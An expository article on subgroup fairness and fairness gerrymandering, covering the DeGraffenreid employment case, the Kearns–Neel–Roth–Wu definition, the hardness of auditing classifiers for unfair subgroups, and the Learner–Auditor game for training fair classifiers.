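# Subgroup fairness and fairness gerrymandering: the work of Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu

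## How a classifier can be fair to each group and unfair to their combinations

Subgroup fairness is a standard for automated decisions about people. It requires a decision rule to treat alike both a few broad groups, such as men and women, and a very large collection of overlapping groups that combine several characteristics, such as Black women over sixty. Michael Kearns, Seth Neel and Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania and Steven Wu of Microsoft Research introduced the standard in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. They posted the paper in 2017 and presented it in 2018 at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences.

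The term "fairness gerrymandering" borrows from electoral politics, where a mapmaker can draw district borders so that a properly run vote gives a lopsided result. Similarly, a decision rule can appear fair to every group an inspector checks but be unfair to combinations of those groups, even if nobody intended it.

The decision rules are binary classifiers, which take a description of a person and answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether to grant a loan or whether to flag a defendant as likely to reoffend. Usually a computer fits the rule to past cases whose outcomes, called labels, are known. Some features in the description are protected attributes, such as race, sex or age, over which someone wants to guarantee fair treatment. The rest, such as payment history, are unprotected.

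Kearns and colleagues work with two common measures of fair treatment. Statistical parity requires the classifier to return yes equally often in every group, whatever the true labels. Equality of false positive rates applies only to people whose true label is negative, such as defendants who did not go on to reoffend. It requires the share of them who get a yes anyway, called the false positive rate, to be the same in every group. Marginal fairness, the usual practice, means checking either measure for one protected attribute at a time, first sex, then race.

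Suppose a population is half Black and half white, and half men and half women, with race and sex independent, so that each of the four combinations makes up a quarter. If a classifier returns yes only for Black men and white women, then half of each race and half of each sex get a yes, and checking one attribute at a time reveals no disparity. But no Black women or white men get a yes. If the labels are fair coin flips independent of race and sex, the false positive rate is also 50% for each race and each sex, but 100% for Black men and white women and 0% for Black women and white men. This example is artificial, but Kearns and colleagues found milder violations of the same kind after training ordinary models on real data.

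### The General Motors case

American judges faced this problem some forty years earlier. In 1975 five Black women who had lost their jobs at General Motors' St. Louis plant sued the company and their union under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal ban on job discrimination. The facts, largely undisputed, appear in the Eighth Circuit's appeal opinion, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Before 1970 the plant had employed one Black woman, a janitor. It hired 6 Black women for hourly production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973, for a total of 155 in a workforce of about 8,500. When a recession followed, the union agreement required the company to lay off the most recently hired workers first. The January 1974 layoffs reached back to people hired in May 1968, and every Black woman in production lost her job.

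The women argued that the seniority rule carried the old exclusion forward, and they wanted to bring that claim as Black women. In the Eastern District of Missouri's *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), Judge Wangelin refused. They could allege race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". He rejected the sex claim partly because General Motors had hired women before Title VII took effect. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw later pointed out that those women were white. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, also quotes the judge's fear of new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". As a description of the difficulty, that is rather good: the number of combinations is exactly what makes subgroup fairness hard to check. (Crenshaw has the company hiring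 no Black women before 1964; on the appeal court's account the near-total exclusion lasted until 1970.)

The ruling carries less legal weight than its fame suggests. After new Supreme Court decisions on seniority systems, the Eighth Circuit upheld part of the result for other reasons, sent part of the case back, and declined to endorse all of the district judge's reasoning. Three years later, the Fifth Circuit went the opposite way in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980). A Black woman in Houston had applied for several promotions, and men or non-Black women had filled every post. The trial judge had counted it in the employer's favor that women held sixteen of thirty-six supervisory positions. The Fifth Circuit held that when a plaintiff alleges discrimination against Black women, an employer's fair treatment of Black men and white women is irrelevant, which amounts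 to rejecting marginal fairness as a defense.

Computer scientists now cite the General Motors case as the real-life version of the toy example. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, set beside it an invented table in which a company hires 50 Black men, 50 white women and nobody else. The St. Louis plant had no such balance between the sexes. General Motors conceded that until May 1970 it had kept women off the assembly line except in areas where it could send them home after nine hours without disrupting production. The case and the example share the inference that if women and Black workers, taken separately, are treated acceptably, then Black women are too.

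### The requirement in numbers

To rule that inference out, Kearns and colleagues write the groups into the definition. Let G be a collection of groups, which they allow to be infinite. Each group g in G is a yes/no function of the protected attributes x, with g(x) = 1 for members. Let D be the classifier. For statistical parity, two numbers describe a group:

- its share of the population, α = Pr[g(x) = 1];
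- its gap, β = |Pr[D = 1] − Pr[D = 1 given g(x) = 1]|, the distance between the overall rate of yes and the group's own rate.

The product α × β is the group's unfairness score. The classifier satisfies the requirement if α × β ≤ γ for every group in G, where γ is a chosen tolerance. For false positives, α becomes Pr[g(x) = 1 and y = 0], the share of people who are in the group and whose true label y is negative, and β compares false positive rates instead of rates of positive predictions. A group whose score exceeds γ is a certificate of unfairness, because anyone who has the data and knows the group can check its score.

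In the example the scores for statistical parity come out as follows.

| Group | Share α | Rate of yes | Gap β | Score α × β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.50 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Black people | 0.50 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Black women | 0.25 | 0% | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| White women | 0.25 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.125 |

With γ = 0.05, the classifier passes if G contains only the groups defined by race alone or sex alone, but fails if G also contains their combinations. The result is the same for the false positive version. Half the Black women are truly negative, so their share is 0.125. The gap is again 0.5, which gives a score of 0.0625, still above γ.

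White women have the same score in the table as Black women because β is an absolute value, so the definition counts favoring a group as a violation just as it does disfavoring one. Under statistical parity, no score can exceed 0.25, so 0.125 is half the maximum. A tolerance of 0.05 allows a gap of 10 percentage points for a group that makes up half the population, 20 points for a group that makes up a quarter, and any gap for a group that makes up 5% or less.

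Hsu and colleagues call weighting by group share a concession to statistics, because a smaller group's rate is harder to estimate from a sample. Courts have faced the same problem. Crenshaw recounts *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter* (1983), in which the judges allowed a Black woman to use only statistics about Black women. Two more promotions would have given Black women their expected share of supervisors, and the judges would not infer discrimination from such small numbers. Critics of the weighting point out that it leaves small groups with little protection.

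### Which groups to count

The definition leaves open which groups G contains, and what it guarantees depends on that choice. One natural choice is the class of conjunctions, which are groups defined by several attributes together, such as Black and female, or Black and female and disabled. Kearns and colleagues point to Facebook's hate-speech rules, which, as ProPublica reported in 2017, protected any group defined by a conjunction of listed attributes, including Black women.

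Conjunctions suit yes/no attributes. For numerical attributes, such as age or income, Kearns and colleagues use halfspaces. A halfspace gives each attribute a weight and includes everyone whose weighted total reaches a threshold. (If the threshold is zero, the halfspace is homogeneous.) Every conjunction of yes/no attributes is also a halfspace. For example, if being Black and being female each count for one point and the threshold is two, the members are Black women. Halfspaces can also define groups that no conjunction can define, such as people with at least two of three listed disadvantages.

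It makes no sense to demand fairness for every possible subset of people, because any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the people it gets wrong. Suppose half the population is truly negative and the classifier wrongly returns yes for a fifth of them. Those people are a tenth of the population. If we define them as a group after the fact, their false positive rate is 100%, against 20% overall, and their score is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, a violation at γ = 0.05. The members of this group have nothing in common except the errors. Kearns and colleagues call this overfitting a fairness constraint. They make the same criticism of an earlier proposal by Zhang and Neill (2016), who searched over all possible subgroups and so risked finding patterns that were only noise. The definition avoids this problem by requiring each group to be a simple function of the protected attributes.

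The same restriction places subgroup fairness between two older families of definitions. Group fairness compares a handful of broad categories and needs no assumptions about the population, but it guarantees little to any individual. Individual fairness guarantees each person either that similar people get similar treatment or that the classifier never favors a less qualified person over a more qualified one. For a binary classifier, the second version amounts to equal error rates across groups of one. Nobody can estimate those rates from data alone, so this version requires an assumption about how qualifications relate to features. Subgroup fairness needs no such assumption, but its guarantee is still about averages. A classifier can satisfy it while treating a person badly, as long as no sizable group in G fares badly too.

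Hébert-Johnson and colleagues independently developed a similar idea, multicalibration, for predictors that return a probability instead of a yes or no. It requires that in every group of a large collection, about 70% of the people with a prediction of 0.7 turn out positive, and likewise for every other value. By 2026, research on multicalibration had extended well beyond fairness. In *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) describe its links to computational complexity and to omniprediction, which means training one predictor that does about as well as any in a given class under many measures of error. They also prove that omniprediction is possible without multicalibration.

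### How much data it takes

A collection of millions of groups, or even infinitely many, doesn't require an impossible amount of data if the groups are simple enough. The measure of simplicity is the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which is the largest number of points that a class of yes/no functions can split in every possible way. Halfspaces over two attributes can pick out any subset of three points in a triangle, but no set of four points can be split in every way. For example, no straight line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other. (Black men and white women are such a pair, so the set of people who get a yes in the toy example is not itself a halfspace.) The VC dimension here is therefore 3, and with d attributes it is d + 1. A finite class of N functions has VC dimension at most log₂ N. The class of all subsets has unbounded VC dimension, which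 expresses the objection to that class mathematically.

Kearns and colleagues show that a random sample gives every group's score to within ε, for every classifier under consideration, once its size is of the order of

(VC dimension of the classifiers + VC dimension of the groups) / ε²,

leaving out logarithmic factors. The classifiers enter because someone training a model picks it after looking at the data. For an auditor who faces one fixed classifier, only the groups matter.

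Suppose people are described by twenty yes/no attributes, and each subset of those attributes defines a group made up of the people who answer yes to all of it. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, such groups. For each group, an auditor wants to estimate the share of the population that both belongs to it and gets a yes from the classifier, to within 0.05 and with 95% confidence. Under Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the truth), a sample of about 740 people is enough for one group. About 3,500 are enough for all million groups at once, because the required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. The unfairness score combines this share with two others, which raises the required sample size by a constant factor. The 0.05 margin applies to shares of the whole population, so the rate of yes within a group that has only thirty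 members in the sample remains just as uncertain.

With fifty attributes there are about 10¹⁵ groups, and by the same calculation the auditor needs a sample of about 7,700 people. A sample of that size is routine to collect, but checking 10¹⁵ groups one at a time is impractical. The auditor therefore needs a way to find the worst group without checking them all, and that search is computationally hard in the worst case.

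## Auditing a classifier: searching for the group it treats worst

An auditor starts with a table that lists the protected attributes, the true label and the classifier's decision for each person. The table omits the unprotected attributes, and the auditor may not know which ones exist. For instance, a credit-scoring company may have bought consumer data that it keeps secret. The auditor must use this table to either output a certificate of unfairness or answer "fair".

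Kearns and colleagues give their auditing algorithm two tolerances, γ and a smaller γ′. If some group scores above γ, the algorithm must, with high probability, return a group that scores above γ′. If no group scores above γ′, it must return "fair". When the worst score lies between the two, either answer is acceptable. The algorithm must also run in polynomial time, which rules out checking 10¹⁵ groups one by one.

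### Auditing as a prediction problem

Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to a standard problem called agnostic learning. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2025), in *Faster Algorithms for Agnostically Learning Disjunctions and their Implications*, define agnostic learning as finding a function whose error rate is at most OPT + ε, where OPT is the lowest error rate of any function in a known class. The labels can come from anywhere, whereas the simplest model of learning assumes that some function in the class produced them all.

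Weak agnostic learning is less demanding. If some function in the class has an error rate of at most 1/2 − ε, the learner must return one with an error rate of at most 1/2 − ε′, for some smaller positive ε′. Random guessing has an error rate of 1/2, so the learner only has to beat guessing by ε′, and only when some function in the class beats it by at least ε.

To turn an audit into a learning problem, treat the classifier's decisions as the labels and try to predict them from the protected attributes alone. Each group in G gives one such prediction: members get a yes and everyone else gets a no. Suppose the overall rate of yes is 1/2, and a group with share α has a rate of 1/2 + β. The prediction is right about two sets of people:

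- members who get a yes, who make up α(1/2 + β) of the population;
- non-members who get a no. Non-members make up 1 − α of the population, and those of them who get a yes make up 1/2 − α(1/2 + β), which leaves 1/2 − α/2 + αβ.

The two shares add up to 1/2 + 2αβ. If the group's rate is below average by β instead, the same sum gives 1/2 − 2αβ, so the opposite prediction (no for members, yes for everyone else) is right with probability 1/2 + 2αβ.

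In the example of the classifier that returns yes only for Black men and white women, Black women have α = 0.25 and β = 0.5, so the formula gives an accuracy of 0.75. This is correct because a rule that predicts the classifier's output as no for Black women and yes for everyone else is wrong only about white men, who are a quarter of the population.

When the overall rate of yes decisions is 1/2, the calculation also works in reverse. If membership or non-membership in a group predicts the decisions with accuracy 1/2 + 2s, the group has an unfairness score of s. The most unfair group is therefore the one whose membership or non-membership best predicts the decisions.

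Kearns and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version. Their lemma guarantees an accuracy of only 1/2 + αβ, and their theorem therefore loses about a factor of two in each direction:

- **From learner to auditor.** Suppose a learner finds a group with accuracy 1/2 + γ − ε whenever some group has accuracy 1/2 + γ. Then an auditor can use it to find a group with score (γ − ε)/2 whenever some group has score γ.
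- **From auditor to learner.** Suppose an auditor finds a group with score γ/2 − ε whenever some group has score γ/2. Then a learner can use it to find a group with accuracy 1/2 + γ/2 − ε whenever some group has accuracy 1/2 + γ.

With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the first direction guarantees a certificate with a score of 0.045. The exact formula, which Hsu and colleagues state for any rate of positive decisions, shows that the loss in score comes from the proof rather than the problem itself. If a learner's accuracy is 0.01 below the best possible, its certificate's score is only 0.005 below the worst group's.

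The theorem assumes that G contains the complement of each of its groups. Halfspaces satisfy this assumption. For conjunctions, which don't, the auditor can get the same effect by running the learner a second time with the labels flipped. Swapping a group for its complement never changes the score. For example, everyone except Black women makes up 0.75 of the population and gets a yes two-thirds of the time, so the gap is 1/6 and the score is 0.125, the same as for Black women.

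To check false positive rates, the auditor removes everyone whose true label is positive and audits the remaining people for statistical parity. The auditor must then multiply the scores from this subset by the share of the population whose true label is negative. In the example that share is one half, so Black women's score falls from 0.125 to 0.0625.

### Why auditing is hard in the worst case

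Because the two problems are equivalent, hardness results for agnostic learning also apply to auditing. Kearns and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can audit every dataset when the groups are conjunctions or halfspaces. The conclusion covers both statistical parity and false positive rates. Woodworth and colleagues had already shown that training a fair classifier can be computationally hard, but with this many groups, even checking a trained classifier is hard.

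*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) sets out an argument by Angluin and Laird that explains the difficulty. The argument starts from vertex cover, the problem of finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. Vertex cover is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast algorithm that always solves it. The argument then turns the network into a population with one yes/no attribute per point. Each point becomes a person who has every attribute except that point's and who gets a yes. Each link becomes a person who has every attribute except those of the two points it joins and who gets a no.

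For each attribute it requires, a conjunction wrongly excludes one person with a yes, and for each link that none of those attributes touches, it wrongly includes one person with a no. Finding the conjunction with the fewest mistakes therefore solves vertex cover.

But an auditor only needs a conjunction that beats guessing, not the best one. Feldman, Guruswami, Raghavendra and Wu proved that finding one is also hard. Even if some conjunction matches 99% of the labels, it is NP-hard to find any halfspace that matches 51%. So even when some group has an unfairness score of about 0.245, nearly the maximum, the auditor may be unable to efficiently find one with a score of 0.005.

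Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that this result does not rule out learners that output a more complicated function than a halfspace. Such a function would not be a certificate in G, but the learner could still support a verdict of "fair", because if a learner with a guarantee cannot beat guessing, then no conjunction can beat guessing by much. Their own learner for conjunctions is of this kind. Its running time is about 2 to the power n^(1/3) for n attributes, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent, compared with about 2 to the power n^(1/2) for the previous best. That is still far from polynomial, and in September 2026 *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (2026) still relied on this bound. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a polynomial-time learner would also solve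 another well-known problem, that of efficiently learning any rule of the form "this conjunction, or that one, or that one".

These results concern the worst case. The theorem guarantees that every fast auditor fails on some datasets, but the datasets in the proofs are contrived. In practice, logistic regression and similar methods often fit halfspaces well. The equivalence holds for each dataset separately, so a method that predicts a classifier's decisions well on a particular dataset can also audit the classifier on it. On this basis, Kearns and colleagues use ordinary learning methods as auditors.

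### Running an audit with ordinary regression

One obstacle remains, because real classifiers rarely return yes exactly half the time. Suppose a bank's classifier approves 10% of applicants. Predicting no for everyone, which corresponds to the empty group, is then right 90% of the time. A group that makes up a fifth of applicants and has an approval rate of 30% scores 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.04, but predicting yes for its members and no for everyone else is right only 82% of the time. A learner that maximizes accuracy would therefore choose the empty group over this one.

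Cost-sensitive classification solves this. Each person carries two costs, one for a prediction of 0 and one for a prediction of 1, and the learner looks for the function with the lowest total cost. Only the difference between the two costs matters, so the auditor can set the cost of leaving someone out of the group to zero. To search for groups with an unusually high rate of yes, the auditor sets the cost of including a person to

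(overall rate of yes − that person's decision) / n,

where n is the number of people and the decision is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

At the bank, including an approved applicant has a cost of −0.9/n and including a rejected one has a cost of 0.1/n. In the group above, approved members are 6% of all applicants and rejected members are 14%, so the total cost is −0.06 × 0.9 + 0.14 × 0.1 = −0.04. This is the negative of the group's unfairness score, as it is for any group with an above-average rate, whatever the overall rate is. The empty group has a total cost of zero. The group with the lowest total cost is therefore the one with the highest score among groups with above-average rates. Flipping the signs of the costs searches for groups with an unusually low rate. Switching to cost-sensitive classification adds no real difficulty, since Zadrozny and colleagues showed that it is equivalent to agnostic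 learning up to polynomial factors.

No fast method is guaranteed to find the group with the lowest cost, so Kearns and colleagues use linear regression instead. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) describes the general method, which fits one regression to each of the two costs and then gives each person the label with the lower predicted cost. One of the costs is always zero here, so a single regression is enough. An audit for false positive rates then works as follows.

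1. Delete everyone whose true label is positive, and compute the false positive rate among the rest.
2. Give each remaining person a cost, namely that rate minus the person's decision.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the cost from the protected attributes.
4. Take as the candidate group everyone whose predicted cost is below zero. Because the regression is linear, this group is a halfspace.
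5. Compute the group's unfairness score on data that played no part in the fit.

With linear regression, flipping the signs of the costs produces the complementary group, so one fit covers both directions. The last step, testing the group on fresh data, is not part of the published experiments. Kearns and colleagues report all results on the data they used for fitting, because they were studying the algorithm's behavior and not how well its results generalize. An outside auditor needs fresh data more, because a search over infinitely many groups can turn up a pattern that is only noise. The fresh sample only has to be large enough to test the one group the search found. Kearns and colleagues' own code, algowatchPenn's *GerryFair*, audits predictions for equal false positive or false negative rates over halfspace groups.

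If a group's score exceeds the tolerance on fresh data, that is good evidence of unfairness, no matter how the auditor found the group. A failed search is much weaker evidence of fairness, because the regression may have missed such a group.

The standard heuristic, linear regression, misses a group in the standard example of fairness gerrymandering, the one with Black men and white women, where neither race alone nor sex alone predicts the decision. The regression adds up the separate effects of the two attributes, and both are zero. On perfectly balanced data it therefore predicts a cost of zero for everyone and returns no group, even though Black women are a halfspace with a score of 0.0625 for false positives. With two attributes, an auditor can get around this by checking all the combinations by hand or by giving the regression an extra column for the product of race and sex, but with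 fifty attributes there are too many products to add.

An auditor could use stronger software by writing the search as an integer program (an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers) and running it through a commercial solver. Hsu and colleagues warn that if the solver finds no unfair group, this does not prove that none exists, because such solvers are fast partly due to rounding and shortcuts that can discard valid solutions. They add that linear regression lacks a guarantee even in principle.

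### Guarantees for Gaussian data

A search that finds nothing counts as proof if the algorithm comes with a guarantee. Since no fast algorithm has one for all data, Hsu and colleagues ask what is possible when the protected attributes follow a standard Gaussian distribution, in which each attribute independently follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance one. Race and sex don't follow this distribution, but the assumption is useful because researchers already had efficient agnostic learners for halfspaces on Gaussian data, and it seemed that these should yield auditors.

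The original equivalence does not provide them, because it relies on weak learning. Several of the known learners guarantee an error rate within a constant factor of the best possible. If the best halfspace has an error rate of 0.45, a guarantee of at most twice that is useless, and auditing mostly involves such cases, where the best group beats guessing by only a little. The usual remedy is boosting, which builds an accurate predictor from many weak ones by giving more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong. But the reweighted data is no longer Gaussian, so the guarantee no longer applies.

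Hsu and colleagues therefore construct a different reduction. Among groups of the same size, a group's score depends only on how accurately membership in it predicts the decisions, and this holds for any overall rate of yes decisions. An auditor can fix a size, find the most and least accurate halfspaces of that size, then repeat for the next size. Going from 10% to 90% of the population in 80 steps adds an error of at most 0.02 to the score. The method needs no reweighting, but it requires a learner whose error is within a small additive amount of the best possible, rather than within a multiplicative factor.

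Such a learner exists for homogeneous halfspaces, whose boundary passes through the center of the distribution. They all contain exactly half the population, so there is only one size to check. This gives a polynomial-time approximation scheme. For any fixed ε, the algorithm returns a group whose gap is within 2ε of the largest, in time polynomial in the number of attributes d. The learner fits a polynomial to the decisions, finds the few directions in which that polynomial varies most, and then tries halfspaces along those directions. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) uses a similar approach.

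The auditor can also test whether the data is close enough to Gaussian for the guarantee to hold. If the data passes and the search finds nothing, the classifier is provably fair to these groups, up to the error allowed. The test alone takes time of the order of d raised to a multiple of 1/ε⁴, and 1/ε⁴ is 10,000 when ε = 0.1, so the scheme is far too slow to use in practice. But it shows that the worst-case hardness can disappear when the data is well behaved.

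### Hiding an unfair group

For general halfspaces, which can have any threshold, Hsu and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can give strong guarantees even on Gaussian data, assuming that a cryptography problem called Learning With Errors is hard. The problem gives many random vectors, each paired with a number. Either all the numbers are random noise, or each is a weighted sum of its vector's entries plus a little noise, wrapped around like the hours on a clock. The weights are secret, and the task is to tell which case holds.

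There is good evidence that this is hard. Regev showed that an efficient solution would give a quantum algorithm for approximating the shortest vector in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions), and Peikert gave a version of this result for ordinary computers. The fastest known algorithms for that lattice problem take exponential time.

A classifier built around a secret direction in the space of attributes turns the puzzle into an audit. The classifier cuts the space into thin parallel stripes at right angles to that direction and returns yes and no in alternate stripes. Its decisions look like coin flips to anyone who doesn't know the direction. If an auditor could reliably tell them from real coin flips, the same method would solve Learning With Errors.

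An unfair group does exist, however. In Hsu and colleagues' proof, two halfspaces with parallel boundaries overlap in a thin band where the classifier almost always returns yes, and at least one halfspace must have a noticeable score. At least one boundary cannot pass through the center, so the proof did not apply to homogeneous halfspaces. Huang and Juba (2026) covered that case in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*.

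They show that the halfspace bounded by the plane through the center, at right angles to the secret direction, is already unfair. Moving outward from the center on that side, the stripes alternate between yes and no, starting with yes. Since a bell curve thins out away from the center, each yes stripe holds slightly more people than the no stripe after it. With stripes a quarter of a standard deviation wide and no noise, about 55% of people in this halfspace get a yes, compared with 50% overall, which gives a score of about 0.025. The proof uses narrower stripes as the number of attributes grows, so the score shrinks slowly toward zero.

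This result is compatible with the polynomial-time scheme that Hsu and colleagues give for the same groups, homogeneous halfspaces, because the two results concern different guarantees. The table shows the difference for Gaussian data.

| Guarantee on the group found | Homogeneous halfspaces | General halfspaces |
|---|---|---|
| Score within a fixed ε of the worst | Polynomial time | Not ruled out by these proofs |
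| Score within 1/(log d)^(1/2 + c) of the worst, for some c > 0 | No polynomial-time algorithm | No polynomial-time algorithm |
| Score at least 1/poly(d) of the worst | No polynomial-time algorithm | No polynomial-time algorithm |

The scheme allows a fixed error ε. Once there are so many attributes that the hidden group's score falls below ε, the scheme may return any group and still meet its guarantee. The auditor would have to make ε smaller as d grows to catch the hidden group, but 1/ε is in the exponent of the running time, which would then no longer be polynomial. The last row rules out even a weak guarantee of finding a group with some tiny fraction of the worst score, because the auditor would have to detect unfairness however slight it was. For general halfspaces, Hsu and colleagues show that deciding whether an unfair group exists, without identifying it, is just as hard.

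The first row matters most for an auditor with a fixed tolerance such as 0.05, and its result is more favorable than the word "hardness" suggests. The lower bounds apply as the number of attributes grows without limit, so they do not show that an audit with twenty attributes is infeasible. But if Learning With Errors is as hard as cryptographers believe, someone could hide a small disparity from every efficient auditor. Neither paper settles whether auditing is hard for conjunctions, which Hsu and colleagues consider more natural groups for an audit and leave to future work.

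## Training a classifier that passes the audit

If an audit finds a group whose unfairness score exceeds the tolerance, the developer can retrain the classifier with a constraint that protects this group. The new classifier may then be unfair to some other group, so the developer has to audit and retrain again. Kearns and colleagues turn this cycle into an algorithm. They prove that, with perfect subroutines, it finds nearly the most accurate classifier that keeps every group's score within the tolerance.

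The formal problem is to minimize the error rate while keeping every group's score for false positives, α × β, at or below γ. The same method works for statistical parity and false negative rates. A solution always exists, because a classifier that gives everyone the same answer has a score of zero for every group. The open question is how much the constraints reduce accuracy.

The algorithm searches over mixtures of classifiers. A mixture picks one of its classifiers at random for each decision. Suppose one classifier returns yes only for Black men and white women, and another returns yes only for Black women and white men. Each has a false positive score of 0.0625 for Black women. A mixture that uses each of them half the time gives everyone a 50% chance of a yes, so every score is zero. In any group, a mixture's false positive rate is the average of its classifiers' rates, weighted by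 the mixing probabilities. Every constraint is therefore linear in those probabilities, which makes the problem much easier to solve. The drawback is that two people with identical records can get different decisions.

### Turning the constraints into a game

There may be infinitely many classifiers and groups, but they can label a fixed dataset in only finitely many ways. By Sauer's lemma, the number of labelings of n people grows no faster than nᵈ, where d is the VC dimension. For example, halfspaces over 18 protected attributes can pick out fewer than 10⁴⁷ different groups from 1,994 records. No computer could list them all, but because the number is finite, the problem is an ordinary linear program and the standard theory applies.

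The next step replaces the constraints with penalties. Each group has two weights, neither of them negative: λ⁺ penalizes a false positive rate that is too low, and λ⁻ one that is too high. Adding the penalties to the error gives a quantity called the Lagrangian:

error + sum over all groups of [ λ⁺ × (α × (overall rate − group's rate) − γ) + λ⁻ × (α × (group's rate − overall rate) − γ) ]

Two parts of the same program act as opposing players. The Learner chooses a mixture of classifiers to make this total small, and the Auditor chooses the weights to make it large. If the mixture violates a constraint, the Auditor can raise the total without limit by increasing that group's weight, so the Learner does best to satisfy every constraint. At equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its choice, the total equals the lowest error that any fair mixture can achieve.

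To prove that play converges, Kearns and colleagues cap the sum of the weights at a number C. The cap makes it possible for the Learner to break a constraint and pay the penalty, but only up to a point. Suppose the players reach an approximate equilibrium, in which neither can gain more than ν by switching. Then the mixture's error is within 2ν of the best possible, and no group's score exceeds

γ + (1 + 2ν)/C.

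The second term comes from comparing the Learner's penalty with the possible reduction in error. Exceeding the tolerance by v adds a penalty of C × v. Since error rates lie between 0 and 1, doing so can reduce error by at most 1, and the approximation allows another 2ν.

### One round of the game

Neither player has to consider all the groups or classifiers one by one. The Auditor's best reply to a mixture is to put all the weight C on the group with the highest score, or to set every weight to zero if no score exceeds γ. Finding that group is the auditing problem again, and it takes one call to an oracle for each direction of unfairness. The oracle is a subroutine assumed to solve cost-sensitive classification perfectly.

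The Learner's best reply also takes one oracle call. Returning no costs nothing for anyone. Returning yes for a person whose true label is positive costs −1/n. For a person whose true label is negative, it costs

(1/n) × [ 1 + sum over all groups of (λ⁺ − λ⁻) × (p − m) ],

where p is the share of truly negative people who belong to the group, and m is 1 if this person belongs to it and 0 otherwise.

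Suppose only one group has a nonzero weight. Its false positive rate is too high, so λ⁻ = 2, and it contains a fifth of the truly negative people. In units of 1/n, a false positive adds 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6 to the total being minimized if it falls inside the group and 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it falls outside. The next classifier will therefore tend to make fewer false positives inside the group and more outside. If λ⁻ were 10, these amounts would be 9 and −1. False positives outside the group would then lower the total, and the classifier that minimizes it would return yes for everyone outside the group, creating a larger unfairness in the opposite direction.

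To avoid such overcorrection, each player responds to the average of its opponent's past choices. In the version that Kearns and colleagues ran, each round works as follows.

1. The Auditor takes the mixture that uses every classifier so far equally often, and looks for the group with the highest score.
2. If that score exceeds γ, the Auditor puts weight C on the group. Otherwise all its weights for this round are zero.
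3. The Learner averages the Auditor's weights over all earlier rounds and computes each person's cost. With C = 10, a group that the Auditor chose in one round out of five has an average weight of 2.
4. The Learner finds the classifier with the lowest total cost and adds it to the mixture.

The output is the final mixture, which may contain thousands of classifiers.

### Two algorithms and their guarantees

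This procedure is called fictitious play. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that it converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games, but only in the limit, with no polynomial bound on the number of rounds.

Kearns and colleagues' other algorithm has such a bound. Its Learner uses Follow the Perturbed Leader, which adds random noise to the accumulated losses and then chooses the classifier with the lowest total. Kalai and Vempala showed that over many rounds this does almost as well, on average, as the best single choice in hindsight, whatever the opponent does. Freund and Schapire proved that if one player has this guarantee and the other always gives its best reply, their average play approaches equilibrium. Because of the noise, each of the Learner's moves is a probability distribution too large to write down. The Auditor therefore replies to a sample from it, and each draw takes another oracle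 call.

The number of rounds that the proof requires is

T = 4√n × ln(2/δ) / ν⁴,

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For 1,994 records and ν = δ = 0.05, T is about 105 million. The proof sets C = 1/ν = 20, so scores may exceed the tolerance by (1 + 0.1)/20 = 0.055. On the Communities and Crime data, which have 1,994 records, an ordinary classifier trained without any fairness constraint has a highest measured score of only about 0.026. It would meet this guarantee already. Reducing the excess to about 0.005 requires ν of about 0.005, and T rises to about 10¹² rounds. These are worst-case figures, and the algorithm might need far fewer rounds in practice, but Kearns and colleagues left testing it to future work.

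Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu ran fictitious play instead, because it is deterministic and needs much less computation per round. They set C to 10, so even at a perfect equilibrium the theorem would allow scores up to γ + 0.1. They also replaced the oracles with the regression heuristic they used for auditing. The evidence for the practical algorithm therefore comes from experiments.

### The 2018 experiments

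Each record in Communities and Crime describes a US community. The task is to predict whether the community's violent crime rate is in the top 30%, so always predicting no gives an error of 0.30. The Learner chose halfspaces over all 122 features. The Auditor searched for halfspaces over 18 protected attributes, such as the percentage of residents in each racial group and the percentage who do not speak English well.

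Kearns and colleagues ran the game with tolerances from 0 to 0.029. Error and unfairness swung widely at first, but most runs had flattened out by 6,000 rounds and nearly converged by 8,000, with the highest score at or near the chosen tolerance. The researchers then pooled the mixtures from all rounds and tolerances and kept those that no other mixture beat on both error and unfairness. These mixtures range from an error of about 0.21 with no measured unfairness to an error of 0.12 with an unfairness score of 0.025.

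The first reductions in unfairness added little error. In the larger study of August 2018, Kearns and colleagues cut the highest score on this dataset from 0.026 to below 0.005, while the error rose from 0.12 to 0.16. For a group with a 10% share, that reduces the largest possible gap in false positive rates from 26 percentage points to less than 5.

In the larger study, Kearns and colleagues also tested whether their algorithm was necessary, since training for marginal fairness might produce subgroup fairness as a side effect. For comparison, they used an earlier algorithm by Agarwal and colleagues, which is based on a similar game over a short list of groups, and gave it only groups defined by a single attribute. They then audited the classifiers from both algorithms for subgroup fairness.

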